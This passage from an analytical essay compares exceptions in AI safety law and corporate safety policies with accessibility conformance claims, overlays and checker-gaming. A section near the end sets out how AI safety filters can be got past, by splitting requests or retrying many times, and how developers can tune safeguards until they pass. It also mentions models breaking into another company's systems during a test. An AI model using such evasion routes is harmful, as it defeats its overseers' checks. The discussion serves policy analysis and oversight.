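SB 53 contains exceptions with similar purposes, though its sponsors accepted several of them to reduce opposition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four, all of which are in the enacted law: a higher revenue threshold, an exemption for good-faith statements, a lower maximum penalty, and confidential treatment of risk assessments for internal use.

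An earlier version of the law applied the main duties only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The final law raises this to $500 million, so that the most demanding duties fall on companies that can afford them. A developer below that threshold may have trained an equally powerful model, but its transparency report only has to give details such as its website, a contact method, the release date, the languages and the intended uses, none of which concern catastrophic risk. The developer must still report critical incidents and must not lie about catastrophic risks.

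Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford compliance, but it is a poor measure of danger because a start-up could spend its investors' money on a very powerful model before it has any customers. Governor Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones.

A false statement about risk does not break the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Estimates of a new risk will sometimes be wrong, and a developer that feared a penalty for every mistake might publish as little as possible. A sincere but careless statement isn't protected, so the standard is stricter than the accessibility template's, which asks only that a vendor know of no defects. But a developer can use the exemption without having marked the statement as uncertain,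 so readers may not learn that it was a guess until the developer has to defend it.

SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A lower penalty exempts nobody, but a company may come to regard a small enough one as the price of an exemption. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30% for repeat offences. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the first penalty could have reached $50 million. A lower figure has some justification, because SB 53 allows penalties for false statements before anyone is hurt, whereas SB 1047's would have applied only when a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The committee offers no specific argument for $1 million.

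**Internal use.** Large developers send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. Secrecy makes sense here because a description of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help someone steal or misuse it. But the committee observes that the most serious risks may emerge well before release. During that period, the public has to rely on a few officials to read the summaries critically.

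California handles redactions better, because a reader at least learns that something is missing. A developer may remove details from its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Where those concerns permit, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the original for five years.

### Europe's optional chapters and research exemption

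The EU's Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company can sign them separately. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It still has to meet the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties, but must show that it does in another way.

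Letting companies sign chapters separately makes sense if they would otherwise sign nothing. A partial signature is also easy to understand if the company names the chapter. "We have signed the safety and security chapter" is as clear as a good remark in a conformance report. A company that signed only that chapter would mislead readers if it said "we have signed the Code."

The AI Act itself may leave a larger gap, because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Lawmakers wanted scientists to be able to experiment without having every prototype regulated as a product. Lawyers disagree about whether this exemption covers the internal tests of a company that already sells advanced AI.

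The broad reading follows the wording of the exemption closely, because an unreleased model is not on the market and evaluating it is plainly testing. However, the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the models' "development" as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

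During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the exemption applies because it had planned a closed experiment. A regulator could answer that the experiment reached another company's computers, and that the public needs protection from such a test whether or not the model is for sale. The regulator has the better argument about the purpose of the law, but the wording gives OpenAI a real defence, especially for the unreleased model. If the exemption is read broadly, a developer could comply fully with the Act even though the Act did not cover its most dangerous work.

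### Promises that depend on competitors

Some developers also reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival doesn't have comparable ones. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, lets the company reduce its requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to acknowledge the change publicly, to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and to share information supporting its claim that they are.

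The rationale is that strict safeguards achieve less once a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, such as instructions from a rival's model for attacking a power station. The danger is that every developer can make the same argument. If one company lowers its safeguards to just above those of its least careful competitor, others can cite the new level to justify lowering theirs. OpenAI's conditions slow this process, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

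Anthropic made a more general change in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing training of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. The new version no longer makes that promise unconditionally. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the case for a delay now depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. In return, Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

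Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the world may be less safe. This could be true, but it was also foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise and already had competitors. A commitment to pause is most valuable when a developer would lose a lot by pausing, and competition is the main reason it would.

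Accessibility has nothing quite like these clauses. A vendor can't enter "Supports" in the keyboard row because a competitor's sign-up form is broken too.

### Which exceptions keep a claim honest?

| Exception | What the public can see | Reasons | When it ends | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C partial conformance | A list of the failing parts | Outside content or an unsupported language | No set date | Anyone who tests the page |
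| Title II burden defence | Perhaps nothing until someone complains | A written statement from the head of the body | No set date | A court |
| Title II delay | The new deadline | Published by the government | April 2027 or April 2028 | A court |
| SB 53 redactions | Usually a note on what is missing | Usually in the same note | No set date | The state, if it investigates |
| SB 53 good-faith exemption | Nothing until a dispute | The developer supplies them afterwards | No set date | A court |
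| SB 53 internal-use summaries | Nothing | Set by the law for every developer | No set date | A few state officials |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | A public acknowledgement | OpenAI's assessment of the rival | No set date | Readers of what OpenAI shares |

The partial conformance statement and the redaction note do the most for honest disclosure, because a customer who reads either one can see what is missing and ask about it. An exclusion deep in an overlay vendor's terms may be just as accurate, but the customer has to find it first. The burden defence is less visible, but it leaves a signed explanation that a court can examine. A public body that first writes this explanation after a complaint is admitting that it skipped a step.

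An exception that changes the scope of a duty leaves no visible omission. Under SB 53, a small developer's report can be complete without mentioning risk. A company that relies on the EU's research exemption isn't missing an assessment, because by its interpretation none was required. Of all the exceptions, these most reduce what readers can learn from a claim of compliance, even if everyone who uses them is truthful.

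Anthropic's revision shows that an organisation can be open about an exception and still give up most of what it promised. Anthropic published the change and gave its reasons, as SB 53 requires. Outsiders could criticise the decision but not reverse it. Once the new version took effect, Anthropic could comply fully with its policy without the pause that the old version would have required.

Expiry dates are rare in both fields, and even the Title II deadline has moved once. The European Accessibility Act, which requires reassessment every five years, is a more practical model. A developer that weakened a safeguard because of a rival could restore it automatically after, say, six months, unless it published new evidence that the rival's model was still available and still poorly protected. Readers could then judge the renewed case for the exception in light of what had happened since.

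## Overlays: software sold as an automatic fix

A website owner with no exception has to repair the site, which usually means paying developers to change the code and testers to check it. Vendors market overlays as a way to avoid most of that expense. The owner pastes a line of code into the site, and the vendor's software is supposed to find and repair accessibility barriers automatically. If overlays worked as advertised, an owner could truthfully claim to meet WCAG even if no one had tested the site with a keyboard or a screen reader.

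### How an overlay works

Perkins Access, an accessibility consultancy, describes some overlays that give visitors a toolbar for changing text size and colours, and others that repair faults in the background as the page loads. Some products do both. The background repairs matter more for conformance, because a toolbar can't add the missing label a screen reader needs to announce what a button does.

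When someone opens a web page, the browser downloads the site's code and builds its own working copy of the page. Screen readers get their information from this copy. An overlay is a script that edits the copy. The University of Minnesota's *6 Reasons to Avoid Using Web Accessibility Overlays* (2022) explains that an overlay does not change the site's code.

Suppose the booking company whose sign-up button responds only to a mouse installs an overlay. In the site's code, the button is just a coloured box with the words "Create account" and an instruction to submit the form when someone clicks. A successful repair would go like this:

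1. The browser downloads the overlay's script along with the page.
2. The script searches the browser's copy of the page for likely faults and finds the coloured box.
3. It guesses that the box is a button, from the wording, the styling or the response to clicks.
4. It attaches a label, so that a screen reader will announce "Create account, button".
5. It lets the Tab key reach the box and makes the Enter key do what a mouse click does.

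A keyboard user can now create an account. The company's own code is unchanged, so the fault returns if the visitor blocks the script or the company stops paying for it. Visitors use the edited copy, so the American Foundation for the Blind goes too far when it concludes that an overlay leaves a site no more accessible than it was. But the repair depends on the guess in step 3, because the code doesn't state what the box is for. A wrong guess may leave the fault in place or add a new one.

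### Wrong guesses

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collected many examples of such failures in its case against accessiBe, which sells an overlay called accessWidget. The FTC's *Complaint* describes the results of manual testing on the websites of accessiBe's customers, including restaurants, banks and estate agents.

Image descriptions were often useless. Photographs of filet mignon and bison had descriptions such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" and "gluten-free item". On another site, the description for lemon-Dijon chicken on a white plate was "cooked food on green ceramic plate". Some descriptions were just file names. An automated check for missing descriptions would pass all of these.

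Other faults affected navigation. On one restaurant's menu, a screen reader announced that the dessert tab was selected when the page was showing appetisers. A five-star rating was read aloud as a "previous" button. In some tables, a blind user would hear the contents of each cell without the column heading, which makes a table of prices or opening hours nearly meaningless. Some pages also had keyboard traps, where a user can't leave part of the page without a mouse. On one reservation form, keyboard users couldn't change the month.

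These examples disprove a promise that the overlay makes *any* website conform. They don't show how often it fails, because the FTC refers only to "a number of" websites. The agency also doesn't usually say whether the overlay caused a barrier or just failed to remove an existing one.

### How much can automated checkers detect?

An overlay can't deliberately repair a fault it hasn't found, so it is limited by what it can detect, just as an automated checker is. Estimates of how much checkers find vary, partly because people count different things.

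Eleven Ways, an accessibility company, says that checkers can detect violations of at most 30% of the success criteria in WCAG 2.2, or about 26 of the 86. The company points out that this isn't the share of actual errors a checker will find. If a page has 100 faults and 80 of them are low-contrast text, a checker that tests only contrast could find 80% of the faults while covering just one criterion. The 20 faults it misses might include a sign-up button that doesn't work.

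Estimates of the share of errors that automated checkers catch are higher but not well explained. Vaimo, a web company, says they catch about 30–40% of all issues but gives no method. *CodeA11y* (2025), a paper on AI coding assistants, draws on earlier research to say that automated tools often find less than half of WCAG violations and raise false alarms.

The highest figure comes from Deque, the company behind the widely used checker axe-core. *Be Wary of Accessibility Guarantees from Anyone* (Roselli, 2025) reproduces a Deque conference slide that put automated testing at 57% in 2024 and forecast 100% for 2025. Roselli gives no method for the 57%. Deque withdrew the video of the talk after practitioners objected. Roselli mentions one obvious difficulty, which is that some pages draw their content as a single picture, so a tool that inspects page elements can't check it.

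The most recent direct test is hard to interpret. Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, ran axe-core on 662 pages, half with known violations and half with corrections. It flagged 93% of the faulty pages, but only 51% of the pages it flagged were faulty, which means it also flagged almost nine in ten of the corrected ones. On F1, which combines the 93% and the 51% into one score, axe-core got 0.66 and a language model got 0.65, both slightly below the 0.67 that a program would get by flagging every page.

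Some of those apparent false alarms may have been real violations, since Oyelayo and colleagues accept that some may remain on the corrected pages. They report "detection rates" for axe-core of 45% for syntax problems, 82% for semantic problems and 40% for layout problems. These rates are consistent with their other figures only if each rate is the share of pages on which axe-core reported such a problem, so the rates don't measure what share of real failures it found.

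It is therefore safer to say that checkers miss a large share of failures than to give a percentage. The exact figure matters less than it seems for a claim of conformance, since one missed failure can make the claim false.

### The accessiBe case

accessiBe has sold accessWidget since 2019, mostly on a plan for websites with fewer than 1,000 pages. In a 30-second video, it promised that every business could "meet ADA and WCAG compliance in 48 hours for only $490 per year". Its marketing said that the toolbar covered 30% of WCAG's requirements and that AI would handle the other 70%. The software would then rescan the site every 24 hours and repair anything new.

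This is a much bolder claim than a vendor makes in an ACR, because the vendor reports on a product it built, while accessiBe was vouching for websites that other people had built and could change at any time. A small business that believed the advertisement might then, in good faith, falsely state in its own accessibility statement that its site conformed.

According to the FTC, accessiBe paid for reviews that buyers could mistake for independent opinions. It paid the website Webdesigner Depot $1,900 for a review in September 2020 and approved it before publication. The review told readers that a website was compliant after the first 48 hours. Webdesigner Depot disclosed the partnership only after readers complained, in small print at the end. accessiBe paid another site $850 for a similar article. It also hired a marketing company to produce more reviews and push criticism down Google's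 search results. In some cases accessiBe, or someone acting for it, asked publishers to leave out any sign that the article was an advertisement.

accessWidget also didn't repair PDFs, Word files, audio, video or certain kinds of image unless the customer bought additional services. It didn't fix pages on another company's domain unless that company used it too, so a restaurant could install the overlay and still send diners to an inaccessible reservation page. The FTC alleged that accessiBe disclosed these limits only in its terms of service, blog posts and minor web pages, if at all.

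The most damaging allegation is that accessiBe's own testers manually checked websites running accessWidget and found errors on nearly all of them, including faults in menus, tables and image descriptions. The librarians who tested vendors' reports had no internal records like these. The evidence is still incomplete, because the FTC doesn't give the number of sites or the dates of the tests, and some of the advertisements may have run before the tests. The FTC didn't have to prove that accessiBe lied, because it alleged that the claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and a company can sincerely believe a claim it has no evidence for.

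The FTC proposed a settlement with accessiBe in January 2025 and later approved it by three votes to none. The company had to pay $1 million and may no longer disguise advertisements as independent reviews. It may not claim that its automated products can make any website conform to WCAG, or keep it conforming, without what the FTC (2025) described in letters to commenters as "competent and reliable evidence". It must also tell customers before they pay that its automated products don't cover some domains.

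The letters say the order "settles charges", so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The complaint is detailed enough to make them credible, but it gives only one side's account.

Some commenters wanted accessiBe to pay more. The $1 million, which is meant for customers, equals about 2,040 annual subscriptions at $490 each. The order's lasting effect is to restrict what accessiBe can claim. The company can keep selling the overlay, and it can still make its old promise if it finds evidence to support it. A clean automated scan probably wouldn't be enough, because the FTC agrees with accessibility experts that no automated tool can establish conformance without manual testing.

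### What tests and users found

Parker Hartman and Tim Gorichanaz of Drexel University avoided one weakness of the FTC's examples by building two websites and planting known errors in them. They then installed three overlays. The sites appeared more accessible in automated tests, but testing with a keyboard and screen reader showed that major errors remained (*Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays*, 2025).

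The overlays did best at adding image descriptions and labelling form fields, though even these repairs had substantial drawbacks. A fuller paper, *Future Imperfect?* (Hartman and Gorichanaz, 2026), found numerous severe errors even when an overlay reported that a page was "100% compliant". Two specially built websites can't show how overlays perform across the web, but because the researchers knew which faults were present before installing the overlays, they could tell that the overlays' own reports were wrong.

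Disabled users are the better judges of whether a partial repair helps. Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara (2024), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays*, surveyed 47 blind and low-vision people and interviewed 12 of them. Of the 34 who rated how well overlays worked, 16 chose "not at all effective", eight "not very effective", seven "somewhat effective" and three "very effective".

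Twenty of the 47 people had stopped using websites, or used them less, because of overlays. The most common reason was that the site had become less accessible, according to *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible* (2024), a summary from CREATE, an accessibility research centre at the University of Washington. Some people couldn't go elsewhere because the overlay was on their utility company's website.

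About half of the respondents had encountered overlays that conflicted with their screen readers. Some overlays include their own screen reader, so a blind visitor may hear two voices at once or find that familiar keyboard shortcuts no longer work.

Overlays clearly cause such conflicts, but other complaints are harder to attribute to them. About 62% of respondents had found missing or incorrect labels on sites with overlays, though many of those labels may have been missing before the owner installed the overlay.

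The sample may also have been more critical than most users. Makati and colleagues recruited through disability organisations that included the National Federation of the Blind, which had condemned accessiBe in 2021. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate the proportion of all disabled users whom overlays harm, but it shows that an overlay can make a site worse for the people it is supposed to help.

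### Is a cheap partial fix better than none?

Some vendors no longer promise full compliance and instead argue that an overlay is better than nothing. Roselli (2025), in *#ARTY Could Get You Sued*, complains that one of them, AAAnow, made this argument in online discussions without mentioning that it sells an overlay. The argument can still be right when a vendor makes it. A small shop may be unable to afford a developer, and a repair the shop may never make doesn't help someone who can't read its pale grey text today.

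Silktide's *Why Overlays Aren’t the Accessibility Silver Bullet They Claim to Be* acknowledges that some organisations can't change their site's code, and that some use overlays in good faith while they wait for proper repairs. A few of the people Makati and colleagues interviewed had benefited from controls for text size and contrast.

Many disabled visitors already use assistive technology, which weakens the argument that an overlay is better than nothing. A blind person's screen reader mostly works on a site with a few missing labels. If the overlay interferes with it, that person is worse off, and some users have installed a browser extension just to block one vendor's overlay. A toolbar that does nothing until a visitor opens it is much easier to defend than a script that edits the page for everyone. Overlays can also do harm indirectly if site owners think the problem is solved and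 put off the real repairs.

AudioEye, which sells automated repairs, admits that some providers overpromised and that their fixes broke websites for disabled users. It advocates combining automation with expert testing, and it defines an overlay as a tool that works without such testing. That definition favors AudioEye by excluding its own product, yet about 45% of the people Makati and colleagues surveyed named AudioEye among the overlays they had encountered. Still, the combination makes sense if experts test each site and someone fixes the problems they find.

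The better-than-nothing argument supports at most a modest claim, such as "this tool adds labels to some form fields", not a claim in an accessibility statement that the site conforms.

### Repair by language models

Language models might guess better than older overlays. A model that can examine a photograph should be able to tell steak from brown bread, and one that can read a page's code may work out that a coloured box is a button. Research from 2026 shows that models can repair many faults but rarely repair all of them and sometimes add new ones.

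Oyelayo and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to repair 308 faulty web pages. After one attempt, the average number of violations per page fell from 3.98 to 1.68, and 80% of the pages improved. Only 26% had no remaining violations that axe-core could detect, and about 30% of the repairs altered the page's structure. Some introduced new faults, such as giving several elements the same identifier, which can make a label point to the wrong item. Letting the model check its work and try up to three times raised the cost by 52% and produced no better results.

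Repairing the site's own code seems more promising, because developers can review the changes and the repairs don't depend on a script. *A11YRepair* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that groups related faults and edits the source files. In a test on 60 software projects, it reduced the number of violations from 8,886 to about 2,060, of which 679 were new. The test cost $160, or less than two cents per original violation.

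Huang and colleagues also checked some results by hand. On ten projects, three rounds of repair removed 87% of the violations the checker reported. The manual check gave a similar figure, 89%, but found six new problems that the checker had missed. In five of them, the system had improved the contrast of some text but spoiled a colour difference that carried information, such as whether the pointer was over a menu item. The manual check covered only violations that the checker had reported, so it doesn't measure how many other faults the checker missed. Developers have accepted 61 of the system's patches into real projects, which is good evidence that at least those repairs were useful.

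The experiment closest to an overlay tested a browser extension that a disabled person could install. In *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026) had small language models rewrite the styling of 20 websites, ten with many faults and ten known for good accessibility. In 100 trials, the changes improved a site 24 times and made it worse 20 times. On the accessible sites, there were 14 improvements and 14 regressions. The models received only the styling rules, not the finished page, so they had to guess which text would appear on which background.

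Wanscher and colleagues then built a safeguard that tests each change in the browser and keeps it only if the number of violations falls and no new type of violation appears. It rejected all 126 harmful changes they tested, though these were scripted rather than generated by a model. They limit the guarantee to what the automated checks can detect. A change that moved the sign-up button to the bottom of the page could still get through if it also fixed some low-contrast text.

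The models in these studies are much weaker than the best ones now available, so the results probably understate what AI can do. Better models alone may not be enough, though. When Huang and colleagues replaced their original model with newer ones, the share of violations removed rose only from 78% to 81%.

Most of these figures measure what a checker found before and after a repair, which may differ from what disabled people experience. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026), a review of the field, found that most tools handle narrow tasks such as writing image descriptions or suggesting local fixes. Researchers rarely test them with disabled users. One exception is *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025), which tested a browser extension that reorganised shopping pages into a more logical order. Blind and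 low-vision participants found the pages clearer and quicker to navigate. Automatic changes to a page can therefore help people, at least when the tool suits the way they already use the web.

### What this implies for filters and automated evaluations

None of these researchers studied AI safeguards, so any lesson for AI developers is an inference. The lesson applies mainly to safeguards that a developer adds around a model. A filter, for example, is a separate program that reads users' requests or the model's answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The model keeps any dangerous abilities it had, much as the booking company's button still doesn't work from the keyboard.

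Suppose a developer sends 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon through its filter, and the filter blocks 990. This is good evidence of how the filter handles similar requests, but much weaker evidence of how it handles a request split into ten innocent-looking questions. It is no evidence about staff who use the model with the filter off, or a thief who copies the model and runs it elsewhere. The developer can truthfully write "our filter blocked 99% of these test requests". To claim "our model can't help anyone build a weapon", it would need to test the whole system in every form people can use.

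Automated evaluations have similar limits. A model that grades another's answers can report only the dangers it can detect, and a developer that repeatedly adjusts a safeguard until it passes may improve the score more than the safeguard. The manual tests by Hartman and Gorichanaz suggest having skilled people try to get past the safeguards in the finished product instead of relying on the automated score.

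The parallel is limited because a filter can prevent harm without changing the model. If criminals can reach a model only through the developer's website, the filter is part of the system they face. Blocking most of their requests may stop careless criminals, but it does less against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers can respond by closing the accounts of people who repeatedly trigger the filter. An overlay vendor has no comparable second defence, so when a repair fails, the customer at the keyboard is stuck.

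Not all AI developers make claims like accessiBe's. OpenAI published the limits of its monitoring in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, whereas accessiBe advertised full compliance despite the errors its testers had allegedly found.

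## Passing the test without serving its purpose

The statement "This site conforms to WCAG 2.1 Level AA" means only that the site meets the criteria, but readers will probably take it to mean that disabled people can use the site. Suppose the booking company rewrites the code of its sign-up button, tests every page by hand and finds no failures, so that its claim is true. A blind customer can now create an account, but when she tries to cancel a booking, she gives up after ten minutes of looking for the link, which is on a page called "Preferences".

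### Problems that no criterion covers

Power, Freire and colleagues tried to measure this gap in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012). They watched 32 blind screen reader users test 16 websites by attempting tasks such as booking concert tickets or looking up council tax. Ten people tried each site and talked through what they were doing. The participants ran into 1,383 problems in total. For each problem, the researchers looked for a directly relevant WCAG 2.0 criterion, then checked whether the page met it.

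| What the researchers found | Share of problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion clearly covered the problem | 49.6% | 686 |
| A criterion covered it, and the page failed that criterion | 42.0% | 581 |
| A criterion covered it, and the page met that criterion | 8.4% | 116 |

Only the middle row contains problems that better conformance might have prevented. The other 58% could have occurred on a page that met every relevant criterion. (At one point the paper gives 49.6% as the share that WCAG covered, apparently confusing it with the share that WCAG did not.)

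The largest group of problems that the guidelines did not cover, 187 of them, concerned information that was not where people expected it. Visitors to a museum's site followed a link to an object in the collection and found nothing about which room it was in. Others encountered slow pages or broken links. On an insurance site, a long argument for buying insurance came before the summary of the plans. A sighted reader can quickly skip the argument, but a screen reader user may have to listen to much of it.

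The 116 problems on pages that met the relevant criterion reflect worse on WCAG. Users couldn't tell where a link led in 117 cases, and in 41 of these the page had met the criterion on link text. Some of the other problems are an argument for a higher level of conformance. Sixteen involved videos that met a Level A criterion with a text description when users wanted a spoken one, which Level AA requires.

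Research on the first version of WCAG had produced similar results. Power and colleagues cite a 2004 investigation by Britain's Disability Rights Commission, which found that the guidelines did not cover 45% of the problems disabled users reported. A much smaller study, with seven users and two websites, found that the guidelines did not cover 73%.

### Should a standard cover them?

Several accessibility specialists thought the researchers had counted the wrong things. Andrew Kirkpatrick, later an editor of WCAG 2.1, agreed that the problems they counted affected users but doubted that they belonged in an accessibility standard. Watson (2012), answering Kirkpatrick on WebAIM's mailing list, argued that a broken link stops everyone equally, and asked whether the guidelines would have to cover factual errors next. Vanderheiden (2013), an editor of WCAG 2.0, explained on a W3C list that the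 standard covers barriers that affect only disabled people, or affect them far more than others, and deliberately leaves out bad design that affects everybody. Vanderheiden described conformance as a minimum and "the beginning" of what one should do.

Power and colleagues had anticipated the objection. In earlier research, blind people had rated the problems they shared with sighted people as more severe than sighted people did, so a shared barrier may not affect everyone equally. But it is hard to tell when a difference becomes disproportionate. Vanderheiden recalled a study in which certain faults delayed blind users about five times as long as sighted users. The blind users also took five times as long over everything else, so the faults had slowed both groups by the same percentage.

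The specialists have a good case about what a law should require, since an inspector can't easily test whether a page is where people expect it to be. But that doesn't help a customer who is looking for the cancellation link. If the standard deliberately leaves out many of the problems that stop blind people, "conforms" means less than most readers will assume.

All the study's participants were blind, so the results don't show how well WCAG serves people who are deaf or can't use a mouse. W3C has added 26 criteria since the study, so the share of problems WCAG covers may have changed. Researchers still start from the study's basic finding, though. *A11yLTLNav* (2026), a paper on detecting navigation failures, gives the example of a dialog box that has the right label but doesn't receive keyboard focus when it opens, so a blind user may be unable to reach its contents.

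The weakest part of the study is its conclusion that users did not encounter fewer problems on sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0. Green (2013), who ran a testing company, pointed out in comments on a related thesis by Freire that 12 of the 16 sites did not reach even Level A. Power and colleagues counted three of those 12 as conforming because each had broken only one Level A criterion, once. By their published totals, the seven sites counted as conforming averaged 59 problems each, and the other nine averaged 108. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with so few sites can easily miss a real effect. However, the nine included Ticketmaster and Ford, whose sites may have been harder to use for other reasons.

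After excluding Ticketmaster as an outlier, the researchers also found a moderate correlation (0.54) between the number of criteria a site broke and the number of problems each user met, so conformance probably helps. Green's view that conformance is necessary but not sufficient for good accessibility seems about right.

### How a hard-to-read colour pair can pass

Even where WCAG covers a problem, the criterion may measure it badly, and contrast is the usual example. Wanscher and colleagues cite WebAIM's finding that 83.9% of home pages had low-contrast text in 2026.

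W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains the minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1. Older display standards recommended 3 to 1 for people with ordinary vision. People with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5, and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.

W3C's *Technique G18* sets out the calculation. A screen colour has a red, a green and a blue value, each from 0 to 255.

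1. Divide each value by 255 to get c. If c is 0.04045 or less, divide it by 12.92. Otherwise calculate ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4. The results are R, G and B.
2. Calculate the relative luminance, which is roughly how much light the colour gives off: L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B.
3. Do the same for the other colour, and calculate (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 belongs to the lighter of the two. The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen.

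Pure red text on a black background passes the test. Red has the values 255, 0 and 0, so R is 1, G and B are 0, and the luminance L is 0.2126. Black has a luminance of 0, so the contrast ratio is 0.2626 / 0.05, or 5.25 to 1.

But people with protanopia, whose eyes lack working red-sensitive cones, see pure red as very dark. The weight of 0.2126 for red describes full-colour vision. Waller (2022), a Cambridge engineer, expects that a formula for people with impaired red-sensitive cones would give red a weight much closer to zero. If the weight were 0.05, the contrast ratio would be only 2 to 1. W3C advises against red on black, but a site can ignore the advice and still conform.

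Three other pairs, calculated in the same way, show where critics disagree with the formula:

| Text and background | Ratio | Result for ordinary text | What critics say |
|---|---|---|---|
| White on pure red | 4.00 | Fails | Most people can read it |
| Mid-grey (118, 118, 118) on white | 4.54 | Passes | No particular objection |
| The same grey on black | 4.62 | Passes | The ratio exaggerates the contrast |

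The University of Kent describes the error on bright red and white as fairly harmless, because a designer can usually choose another colour. It is more worried about pairs such as blue on grey, which can pass although most people struggle to read them. The grey pairs illustrate a complaint that the formula overstates contrast for dark colours. When the background is black, the denominator of the contrast ratio is only 0.05, so slightly lighter text raises the ratio a lot. *The most overlooked accessibility issue in digital design*, a blog post by the agency Nexer Digital, reports research by Andrew Somers in which the formula greatly overestimated contrast whenever one of the colours was close to black.

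### The rival formula

Somers developed an alternative, the Advanced Perceptual Contrast Algorithm (APCA), which estimates how different in lightness the text and background look to a person, rather than calculating a ratio. Its score, Lc, depends partly on whether the text is lighter or darker than its background. The minimum Lc depends on the size and weight of the text. The University of Bath's *The times they are a-changin' (for how we measure colour contrast)* gives Lc 45 as the minimum for heavier text such as headings. Red on black scores Lc 40, which Waller considers too low for any text that people need to read.

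WCAG and APCA often disagree. Waller generated 8,000 random background colours, and 5,298 of them passed WCAG's test with black text. Of those, 47% fell short of APCA's Lc 60. With white text, 2,848 backgrounds passed WCAG's test and 4,629 reached Lc 60, so a switch to APCA would permit many combinations that now fail WCAG's test.

These figures show how much the formulas differ, but not which one is right. Waller thinks APCA is considerably better for people with impaired colour vision, but still wants research with more kinds of people, screens and text. APCA uses the same weights for red, green and blue as WCAG does, and when Waller wrote, neither formula accounted for the colour of the page around a button. There is strong evidence that WCAG's formula is wrong about red on black, since W3C largely agrees, but weaker evidence that APCA is better for everyone.

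APCA also isn't the next official standard, although people often describe it that way. Roselli (2026), in *WCAG3 Contrast as of April 2026*, explains that it appeared in early drafts of WCAG 3 only as an exploratory idea, and that the working group removed it from the July 2023 draft because it lacked support. W3C's *Text contrast sufficient (minimum)*, a draft requirement for WCAG 3, leaves the choice of formula open and notes that people with red-green colour deficiency may need a separate requirement. Myndex, in *Tuttle and Buttle*, defends APCA and blames "obstructionists" for setting WCAG 3 back. Roselli doesn't expect WCAG 3 before 2030.

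There are good reasons to keep an imperfect threshold in the meantime. Anyone can check it, and designers know when they have done enough. yatil points out in *WCAG 3 is not ready yet* that a site built to WCAG 3 might fail an audit against WCAG 2. Roselli warns that a company that replaces the current formula with APCA takes a legal risk, because the law still refers to WCAG 2.

A careful designer can often satisfy both. In Waller's sample, about 2,800 backgrounds passed both tests with black text. WCAG's threshold does little harm as long as people treat it as a minimum. It does more harm when an organisation approves a colour pair because it passed, without checking whether people can read it.

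### A perfect score for a page nobody can use

Most of the organisations in these examples are at least trying to build something usable, but the web developer Manuel Matuzović set out to build something unusable. In *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, he starts with a simple, accessible page containing a heading, some text and a short form. He then makes it worse in stages, checking that it still scores 100 out of 100 for accessibility in Lighthouse, the testing tool in Google's Chrome browser.

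The page still scores 100 after one attribute hides all of it from screen readers and a few lines of script cancel every key press. It keeps that score after a rule disables the mouse and the last main step fades the text until it is almost invisible.

By October 2021 Lighthouse could detect two of these tricks. Matuzović got around the first check by making the links and form fields impossible to select, and the second by fading the text with a different command. In a later talk, recorded by Conffab, he repeated the demonstration and ran the page through axe DevTools, a browser extension with a fuller set of rules. The only problem it reported was that users had no way to skip repeated content.

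The page doesn't conform to WCAG. It fails the keyboard and contrast criteria, and a person would notice within seconds. Matuzović fooled the program that checks pages against the standard, but the manual testing that a proper claim requires would catch these failures.

Better programs can narrow that gap. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents one criterion each and let them operate the page. The agents found 67 of the 78 problems (86%) that expert auditors had reported on scholarly websites, while axe-core found 36%. They also caught nine of ten keyboard problems missed by both axe-core and a language model without tools for operating the page. Only 56% of the problems the agents flagged were in the experts' reports, although some of the rest may have been real. A tool that presses the Tab key should be harder to fool than one that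 only reads the code, but the pages in this study were not designed to fool a checker.

### The same failures in AI safety tests

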